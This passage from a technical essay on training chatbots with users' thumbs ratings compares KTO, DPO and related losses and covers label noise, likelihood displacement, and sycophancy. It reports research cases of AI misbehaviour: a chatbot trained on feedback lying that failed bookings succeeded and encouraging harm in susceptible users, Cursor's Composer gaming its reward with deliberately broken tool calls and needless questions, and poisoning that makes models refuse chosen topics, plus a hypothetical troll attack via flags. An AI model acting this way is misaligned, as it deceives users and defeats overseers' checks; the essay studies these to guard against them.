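Large weights increase the harm from mistaken ratings. If λ_U is 6 and λ_D is 1, one false flag pushes a good answer down six times as hard as one honest like pushes it up. Suppose many similar good answers get both likes and flags. With equal weights, training would push these answers down on average only if flags outnumbered likes. With the 6-to-1 weights, just over one flag in every seven ratings would be enough.

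### Does KTO tolerate wrong labels?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO handles noisy feedback well because its push weakens when *r* is either very high or very low. The top row of the last table shows a flagged answer with an *r* of +50. Training on other examples has made this answer much more likely despite the flag, so the flag may well be a mistake. At this *r*, KTO pushes against the answer very little, while NPO pushes twice as hard as it did at the start.

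One of their experiments supports this indirectly. When they changed the curve so that answers on the "wrong" side kept a strong push, Zephyr's reasoning score fell from 52.6% to 43.2% and its mathematics score from 53.5% to 42.5%. One would expect these drops if UltraFeedback contains many misleading examples. But they did not check whether the examples with a faded push were mislabelled, and they did not reverse a known share of labels to see how KTO performed.

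KTO also helps against random errors because, when the weights are equal, a like and a flag on the same answer push equally hard in opposite directions. If a share ε of the ratings is wrong, the average push is (1 − 2ε) times what it would be with correct ratings. With ε = 0.3, 40% of the push remains, still in the right direction. With the error rates from the BlenderBot audit, 26% would remain for good answers and 68% for bad ones.

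Statisticians call losses with this kind of balance symmetric. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that they are robust to wrong labels on pairs of answers, even when errors in one direction are more common. The proof relies on swapping the two answers in a pair, which evens out the two error rates. A thumbs rating covers only one answer, so there is nothing to swap, and a developer who uses thumbs still has to account for each error rate separately.

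Wrong labels weaken the preferences learned by DPO, the method for pairs. According to a theorem in *ROPO* (2024), if people truly prefer one answer 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are reversed, the best-fitting DPO model will put the preference at 74%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO for two passes over the data. Its win rate against the same method on clean labels fell from 50% with no reversed labels to 34.5% at the highest share of reversed labels tested.

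Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theorem about raters who contradict each other. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model is 100 times as likely to give B. With β = 0.1, the best DPO solution multiplies A's probability relative to B's by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, which still leaves B ahead. A KTO step raises A relative to B. This doesn't establish a clear advantage for KTO, because the theorem compares DPO's final solution with a single KTO step. DPO also raises A relative to B at first, and it stops because the preferences of the other 40% also affect its loss.

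With equal weights, KTO favours the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. It also means that if trolls supply 60% of the ratings on an obscure subject, KTO will move towards their answer.

### Why a false flag still does damage

The fading push doesn't protect against false flags at the start of training, when *r* and z₀ are both zero and every answer gets the largest possible push, 0.25. A false flag on a good answer then pushes as hard as an honest flag on a bad one. With unfiltered flags like BlenderBot's, about half of the initial pushes would be against good answers.

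The push against a good answer can fade later in two ways. Other ratings can make the answer more likely, but *r* has to rise 22 points above z₀ before the push falls to 0.09. This may happen on a subject with plenty of honest likes. Otherwise, the push fades only after the false flag has made the good answer much less likely.

Honest flags can lose their effect for the same reasons. This happens to the pharmacist's flags when other users like the flagged answers, which raises *r* for answers of that kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but important. They suggest a lower β and more passes over the data, but this would also strengthen the effect of false flags. KTO doesn't stop a targeted attacker either. The main experiments that planted false financial news through ratings used KTO. A developer still has to filter the ratings before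 using KTO.

### Single ratings or pairs

Comparing two answers to the same prompt has one clear advantage. If the user is annoyed by the news itself, such as a late train, that annoyance affects both answers and cancels out. KTO instead compares the flagged answer with z₀, a baseline computed from a batch of unrelated prompts, so the user's annoyance at the news counts against the answer.

Despite this, KTO did as well as DPO or better in its designers' own tests, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, they trained Mistral 7B on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset and gave KTO only one answer per prompt, which reduced the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so this shows only that KTO did about as well as DPO. The gap was wider,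 at 73% against 62%, when KTO used all the answers and people did the judging. In another test, KTO beat DPO on Llama 7B even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

Other groups have had less success with KTO. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compared the methods on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. KTO averaged 8.78 out of 10 on the MT-Bench test and DPO averaged 9.05, but nearly all of that gap came from Mistral. On the other three models, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other.

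Some of this disagreement may come from the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. Jung and colleagues used the same rate for both, a fifth of the starting rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

Jung and colleagues also identified a problem specific to thumbs ratings. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up ratings will be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down ratings on coding prompts. Training may then lower the probability of coding answers in general. They simulated this by giving some prompts from one set of tasks only good answers and some prompts from another set only bad ones. When three-quarters of the data was one-sided in this way, training with KTO made a 1.6-billion-parameter model worse than before on the set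 of tasks that had received the bad answers.

Their alternative, binary classifier optimization (BCO), multiplies the loss on each flagged answer by

P(like | prompt) / P(flag | prompt)

which a small classifier estimates from the prompt alone. If 20% of the ratings on coding prompts are likes, a flag there gets a weight of 0.25. If 80% of those on writing prompts are likes, a flag there gets a weight of 4. BCO did better than KTO in the simulation, but it has an awkward side effect, because it discounts complaints about the subjects where the chatbot is weakest. BCO also replaces KTO's curve with a logarithmic one, whose push doesn't fade for answers on the wrong side. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) counts this kind of steady push as an advantage, though it would let a false flag keep working for longer.

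Most of these comparisons use cleaner data than a thumbs button provides. Researchers commonly take pairs of answers that somebody has already compared, and mark the winner as good and the loser as bad. *Humanline* (2025) did this to compare KTO with DPO on equal terms. *SeaPO* (2025) found that KTO was less sensitive than DPO to poor-quality pairs, but those pairs were poor because both answers could be correct, not because a rater had chosen the wrong label. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used KTO on real users' complaints and praise.

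Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback already consists of single ratings, particularly if likes far outnumber flags or the reverse. They expect DPO to work better on pairs with few errors and contradictions. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) describes another method that needs no pairs and can learn from good examples, bad examples or a mixture.

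A developer who has only thumbs ratings could still build preference pairs by having the chatbot write a second answer to each prompt whose first answer was flagged. If a reward model is used to choose the better answer, the pairs will contain its mistakes as well as the users' false flags.

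## What the model says in place of the punished answer

A user who flags an answer rejects it without supplying a better one. Training moves probability from the flagged answer to other answers, which can be worse. The loss functions in the previous section limit how hard training pushes a flagged answer down, but give the developer much less control over what replaces it.

### Where the probability goes

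Suppose a model has only four possible replies to a prompt, and the developer uses the naive loss to take one large training step against a flagged reply. The result depends on how likely the model was to give that reply before the step.

| Reply | Before | After a flag on A | After a flag on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74.3% | 89.0% |
| B | 15% | 19.8% | 8.7% |
| C | 4% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| D | 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

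A flag on A, the most likely reply, makes the other three more likely. If a user instead flags D, the least likely, training raises the scores of the other replies in proportion to their probabilities, so A's score rises far more than those of B and C. D then loses only 0.8 percentage points of probability, while B and C, which nobody flagged, together lose 8.2, so the flag makes the model worse if B was the right answer.

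Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where it makes a model's answers less varied. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the damage to continuing to push down answers that are already very unlikely, not to training against bad answers in itself. Its method therefore weakens the push only on the very unlikely answers.

### When the good answer becomes less likely too

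DPO trains on pairs that each include a good answer, but it can still make answers outside the pair more likely. Its loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, even if both become less likely. For example, training could cut the good answer's probability from 40% to 20% and the bad one's from 20% to 1%. The loss would fall because the good answer would go from twice as likely as the bad one to 20 times as likely. The total probability of all other answers would rise from 40% to 79%.

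Training can reduce the loss but also make the preferred answers less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest test, the researchers used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked it to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted some probability to "No" and "Never". Some shifts were harmless. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability to variants such as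 a lower-case "yes".

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each word in its vocabulary as another list of the same length. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training on this pair moves the text's list in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

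Suppose each list had two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic. "No" might be (1, 0.2), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −0.5). Then "No" minus "Never" is (0, −0.8). The negative meaning cancels because both words share it, and only the difference in emphasis remains. A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 0.8 and that of "No" by 0.16, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.4. The lists in a real model are much longer and harder to interpret, but the same cancellation can happen whenever the two answers are similar.

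### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models safer. They had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a set. A judge model labelled which answers were refusals, and the researchers marked refusals as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. After DPO training on these pairs, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on unsafe prompts held back from training.

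The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training the models to make one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and compliant answers became more likely. Training only on pairs with two compliant answers also lowered the refusal rates.

To find the harmful pairs, they developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, it adds up the model's internal lists of numbers at every position. If H₊ is the total for the preferred answer and H₋ the total for the rejected one,

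CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the products. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. On general preference data, the preferred answers lost more probability in sets of pairs with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest. Comparing the answers' wording did not predict this.

Raw CHES scores tend to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so the researchers adjusted for length before filtering the safety data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, training raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. Training on the full dataset with an added ordinary loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

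These results matter to a developer who turns flags into pairs by having the chatbot write a second answer. The new answer will often resemble the flagged one, and a slightly better version of a bad answer may be the wrong thing to train on. Using the model's own recent answers doesn't remove this risk, since Razin and colleagues also used them. They didn't test KTO, but it also has to make flagged answers less likely.

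### Negative examples in reinforcement learning

Displacement also occurs outside DPO, in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that, under GRPO, correct answers often gain very little probability or lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use tools and proves that the problem gets worse when the wrong answers are unlikely or when the model represents them much like the correct ones.

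*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon and proposes changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. According to its analysis, training against rejected answers quickly enlarges the model's errors in directions where the loss curves sharply. The proposed optimiser avoids sharply curved regions, which could make a developer's training safer, but it can't supply a good answer when the training data has none.

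In one case, negative examples also worked well on their own. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems using only their own wrong answers. On a single try, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of the problems in one test before training, 75.7% after training on wrong answers alone, and 74.1% after training on right answers alone. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 96.9% both before training and after training on wrong answers, but only 91.2% after training on right answers, which had made its attempts less varied.

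The conditions were favourable. A program checked every answer, so the negative labels were reliable, and the model learned from answers it had just produced. The Qwen models were also already strong at mathematics, so a good alternative was often among the likely answers. Even so, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. A version that also used right answers, at a tenth of the weight, avoided this decline and scored 76.6% with one try and 96.7% with 256 tries.

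Users' flags are less reliable, and they usually concern answers from an older version of the chatbot. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to balance good and bad examples in old data. Their method gives each answer the weight

weight = reward − V

where V is a constant that the developer chooses. If good answers have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, then V = 0.3 pushes good answers up with a weight of 0.7 and bad ones down with a weight of 0.3. In a simplified model, the researchers prove that training improves on the old chatbot as long as V is below the average reward in the data. When V reaches that average, the range of answers shrinks abruptly, typically to a single answer.

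With rewards of 0 and 1, staying below that point means giving the good examples more total weight than the bad ones. BlenderBot's users left slightly more flags than likes, so weighting every rating equally would put a developer just past that point. The theorem doesn't cover a full chatbot trained on a mixture of data, but the researchers' experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B also favoured a cautious V. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the total weight of likes at least equal to that of flags.

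### Seven versions of BlenderBot

The BlenderBot 3x project has the most direct comparison of replacements for an unsafe answer. Xu and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter chatbot they had trained on answers labelled by the reward model. They used a safety classifier to find unsafe bot messages in the deployment data, then tried five ways of training on them.

The table shows the share of replies that the reward model judged good, the word overlap with an expert's answers (F1), and the share of replies that were safe in the most hostile conversations. In those conversations, the original safety system marked at least 5% of the messages, and the reward model judged the bot's original reply bad.

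| Version | Reward-model score | F1 | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 83.3% | 16.52 | 64.2% |
| Reward-model labels, no safety training | 90.4% | 17.48 | 59.8% |
| Unsafe answers as negatives | 71.3% | 12.27 | 64.8% |
| One fixed safe reply as a positive | 39.7% | 13.82 | 99.4% |
| Varied, topic-specific safe replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 99.4% |
| The same, plus negatives against safe replies in harmless conversations | 90.4% | 17.18 | 99.6% |
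| The same, plus unsafe answers as negatives | 88.8% | 17.35 | 99.8% |

Training on the reward model's labels made the chatbot better overall but no safer, even though the reward model had been trained partly on safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels reflected many qualities besides safety, and that some of the answers labelled good were unsafe.

Training on the unsafe answers as negative examples with the Cringe loss improved safety by only five points and often made the chatbot incoherent. The researchers think the chatbot had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. The Cringe loss promotes alternative tokens that already have a high probability under the model, and in an abusive exchange these may well lead to another insult or a broken sentence.

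The next version learned to answer every unsafe context with the same sentence, which called the subject sensitive and asked to talk about something else. This nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but the chatbot also changed the subject in harmless conversations. The sentence appeared so often in the training data, with so little connection to what the user had written, that the model learned to use it almost anywhere. Its reward-model score was 39.7%, low enough that few people would want to talk to it.

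To tie the reply to its context, Xu and colleagues extracted a name or other entity from the last message and inserted it into one of several templates. If the user was abusive about a politician, the reply would name the politician as the sensitive subject. The model could then learn which contexts needed a cautious reply, and the reward-model score recovered to 87.7%. F1 remained below the original chatbot's because the model still used the safe replies too often.

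Adding harmless conversations with a safe reply as the negative example fixed most of this. The Cringe loss had failed when it was used to make unsafe answers less likely, but it worked here because the model already had plenty of good replies to a harmless conversation, and those could become more likely instead.

Adding the unsafe answers as negatives again changed little. Xu and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but the reward-model score fell by 1.6 points while the other two measures rose by about 0.2. Differences this small could be due to chance, so it is best to treat the last two versions as equal.

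The safety figures look better than they should because the same kind of classifier found the unsafe training examples and graded the results. Training the classifier on annotated messages from the BlenderBot deployment raised its score on deployment data from 51.4 to 98.4 out of 100, but lowered its score from 86.2 to 78.7 on messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier. A fixed template is also very easy for a classifier to recognise as safe. The chatbot clearly learned to produce the templates in hostile conversations, but a person might have found some of those replies unhelpful.

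### Replacements that still help the user

A request to change the subject is a poor answer to somebody with a legitimate question. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow. For each answer, one reward model scores helpfulness (*h*) and another scores safety (*s*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

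reward = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Multiplying these gives a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that leaves out the dangerous details, explains why, and suggests a safer way forward might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would favour this third answer. The helpfulness score counts useful alternatives as well as direct answers, so the model can earn a high reward even when it must refuse.

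In one example, a user asked for technical details about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request sounded professional, but refused outright when a request for the same information was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the details and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

Yuan and colleagues also used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful, and about as safe on clearly malicious ones. Among answers graded safe, its answers were also more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar goal without retraining, by adjusting the model's internal activity so that a refusal comes with an explanation and constructive alternatives. Neither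 project learned from users' flags, but a developer could use answers like these as the good answer when a flag concerns safety.

### Turning a flag into a training example

The reason a user picks from the menu can help the developer choose a replacement. If the answer was off-topic, the developer can have the chatbot generate another and use a reward model to check that it addresses the question. A false statement needs a correction from a reliable source, because a second attempt may repeat the mistake or make a new one. BlenderBot's menu combined "nonsensical" and "incorrect", which should have been separate because nonsense usually needs only another attempt. An "other" flag doesn't help the developer choose a replacement and is the least reliable kind, so little is lost by leaving it out.

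A safe completion might be the right replacement for a message flagged as "inappropriate", but only after someone checks the flag. Crowdworkers judged nearly half of the BlenderBot messages with that flag to be good answers. If Meta had replaced every flagged message with a refusal, it would have taught the chatbot to refuse in those cases too.

If no good replacement is available, the developer can drop the flagged answer or give it a small weight. It also makes sense to ask the current model the same question several times. If it no longer gives anything like the flagged answer, pushing that answer down further would help little and could damage other answers through the squeezing effect. If the model still makes the mistake, its new answer is a better negative example than the logged one, which is consistent with the gains from BlenderBot's second round of training.

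A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the damage from a bad replacement answer, but it doesn't supply a better one. Le Roux argues that this penalty, early stopping and a baseline like Arnal and colleagues' V all stabilise training on old data by partly or wholly ignoring the bad examples. The model therefore learns less from honest flags.

During training, the developer should track the probability of good answers directly, because the gap between the probabilities of good and bad answers can be misleading, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* points out. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, someone watching only the gap would have wrongly thought that training was going well.

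### What a troll gains from automatic refusals

Suppose a developer automatically replaces every answer flagged as inappropriate with a polite refusal, then trains the next version of its chatbot on those refusals. An airline's supporters want the chatbot to stop explaining how passengers can claim compensation for cancelled flights, so they ask about compensation from many accounts and flag the correct answers they receive as inappropriate. The next version of the chatbot then learns to avoid the subject.

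No published experiment has tested this attack through a flag button, so what follows is reasoning. The closest evidence is from a 2025 paper by Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* found that a small share of poisoned training examples could make models refuse harmless topics the attacker chose while barely affecting other topics. In that study the attackers supplied the refusals themselves, whereas here the developer's software would write them.

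This attack would be easier than planting a false statement, because the trolls don't have to get the chatbot to say anything unusual. It would probably also be more effective than ordinary false flags. If the developer only makes the flagged answers less likely, their probability may shift to other correct explanations of the compensation rules, whereas automatic refusals shift it to the refusal. Topic-specific templates, which worked well for BlenderBot, could make the attack worse by linking the refusal to the airline's name.

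The damage could also last, because once the chatbot refuses to discuss compensation, it produces no good answers on the subject for honest users to like. Those users can flag the refusals, but a developer who expects people to complain about justified refusals may discount the flags.

Sincere users can cause this too. If enough of them flag accurate answers about a subject they find distasteful, the same software will train the chatbot to avoid that subject.

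The simplest defence is to check each flag before acting on it. In their safety experiment, Xu and colleagues chose the unsafe examples with a classifier, so a user's flag alone could not create a refusal. A developer can require a similar judgement, made without seeing the flag, before adding any refusal to the training data. The developer should also add harmless questions about the same subject, with good answers as positives and refusals as negatives. For the airline, these would include ordinary questions about compensation. If the model suddenly refused more of them, the developer would have a reason to inspect the flags.

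## When honest ratings mislead, and how to catch it before release

A developer could remove every troll and still train a worse chatbot, because helpers also reward answers that please them. Someone who plans to quit a job without savings may sincerely like a reply that praises their courage. Filters for dishonest ratings would keep that thumbs-up, because the user has a good record and many other people would have given the same rating. If enough ratings are like this, training makes the chatbot sycophantic.

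### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory of each user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. The company thinks the thumbs signal probably amplified the increase in sycophancy, but it reports no experiment that separates this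 signal's effect from those of the other changes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless alone can add up. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, the totals are

- honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

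Training still favours the honest answer. Suppose the developer then adds another signal, also with a fifth of the weight, that scores the two answers as the thumbs do. The main signal's share falls to 0.6, and the totals become 0.68 for the honest answer and 0.72 for the flattering one, even though either addition would have passed a test on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the new version.

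The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI says such tests measure things like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test was partly circular, like grading BlenderBot 3x with the reward model that had labelled its training data.

By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

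### How strongly people prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who talked to the affirming model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

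Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so asking users to rate more carefully would probably not help much. But the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference could be a dislike of criticism.

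The preference looks weaker in the data that developers have used for training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

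| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with valid claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to organic feedback, strongly favoured agreement with users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets also contain different questions, so differences between raters may not fully explain the differences in results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, then reweighting it so that it doesn't train the model to agree with users who need correcting.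 They also warn that rewarding agreement with many valid claims could teach a model to agree more generally.

Models can be sycophantic before they are trained on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after every major stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The study did not cover rewards from a live thumbs button, so it doesn't rule out that the signal OpenAI added caused sycophancy. Still, developers can't assume that ratings made a model sycophantic without checking its score from before it was trained on them.

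A developer can also check before training whether the reward is likely to make the chatbot more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers that the reward scores highly. The developer could have the current chatbot answer a set of prompts many times and score the answers with the reward model. If 20% of all the answers endorse a user's false claim but 40% of the top-scoring ones do, training on that reward will probably make the chatbot agree with more false claims.

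### A chatbot that misled only some of its users

An average will reveal a chatbot that flatters everybody, but it can hide one that behaves badly with a small minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained such a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, a second model rated the conversations as those users would, and the researchers used KTO to train the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

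In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them to give in. In another, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Such harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

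The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest preferred sound advice. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and advised the others properly. It could distinguish the two groups because each prompt included some background on the user, and the susceptible users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when these traits were not stated directly. Harmful replies earned likes after one kind of prompt and flags after the other, so training can produce this behaviour without any plan to exploit anyone.

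Such a narrow fault is easy to miss. Even if every susceptible user got a harmful answer, the overall rate would be only 2%, and someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers. The chatbot also scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, much as planted claims barely changed general-knowledge scores.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

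The second remedy was a veto. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and removed it if the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that turned the vetoed conversations into negative examples. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This was harder for the veto model to recognise. In the therapy and political scenarios, it recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

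The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected ratings to go wrong, so these results don't show how often the problem would arise in public use. A current model would also be better at vetoing than GPT-4o-mini. But the susceptible users' ratings reflected what they wanted at the time, so a trust score would be unlikely to mark them down.

### Live training at Cursor

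*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a much faster loop at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained, which avoids some of the problems of training on older versions' answers.

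In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error. The rewards probably drew on the same signals. If so, the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because it measured what the model had been trained to improve. Still, a lasting edit is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, because broken code is less likely to please users than flattery is.

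Composer found two ways around the reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to send a correctly formed request, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

To see why, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is *q*, the average reward for an honest attempt is

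q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

When a task has less than a 50% chance of success, the average reward for an honest attempt is negative, so a broken call does better. Broken calls can become more common even if training never rewards them directly, because they take up some of the probability that failed attempts lose. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this calculation, a broken call would then get a reward of −1, and an honest attempt could never do worse than that.

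The second trick was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. This was harder to spot than a broken call because a question is sometimes the right response. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less, so Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline.

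Discarding data can therefore create an incentive, and the same could happen with thumbs ratings. Users often flag justified refusals, so a developer might decide to ignore every flag on a refusal. The chatbot could then be penalized for trying to answer but not for refusing, and over several rounds it would probably refuse more. Checking the flagged refusals and keeping the flags on those that were wrong would be safer. Deleting the pharmacist's ratings has a similar effect, because only the likes on wrong answers about drugs then remain.

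Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the tasks come from real users than when they are simulated, and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is fair for code, where the user soon finds out whether the program runs. It is less convincing for advice, since a user who enjoys bad advice has no reason to report it.

### Tests that the ratings never touch

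A developer who trains on ratings needs a test set whose questions and answers come from another source. The developer should not use it to train the chatbot or the reward model, or to tune filters or trust scores. Cursor runs each new version of Composer on a suite of tests before deployment and looks for significant declines. The suite includes CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers' work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions where the model should leave the code alone. These could catch a model that asks too many questions or edits code when it shouldn't.

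For a general chatbot, the set should include questions where the right answer will disappoint the user. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, already had a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4. For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, the rate was 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not.

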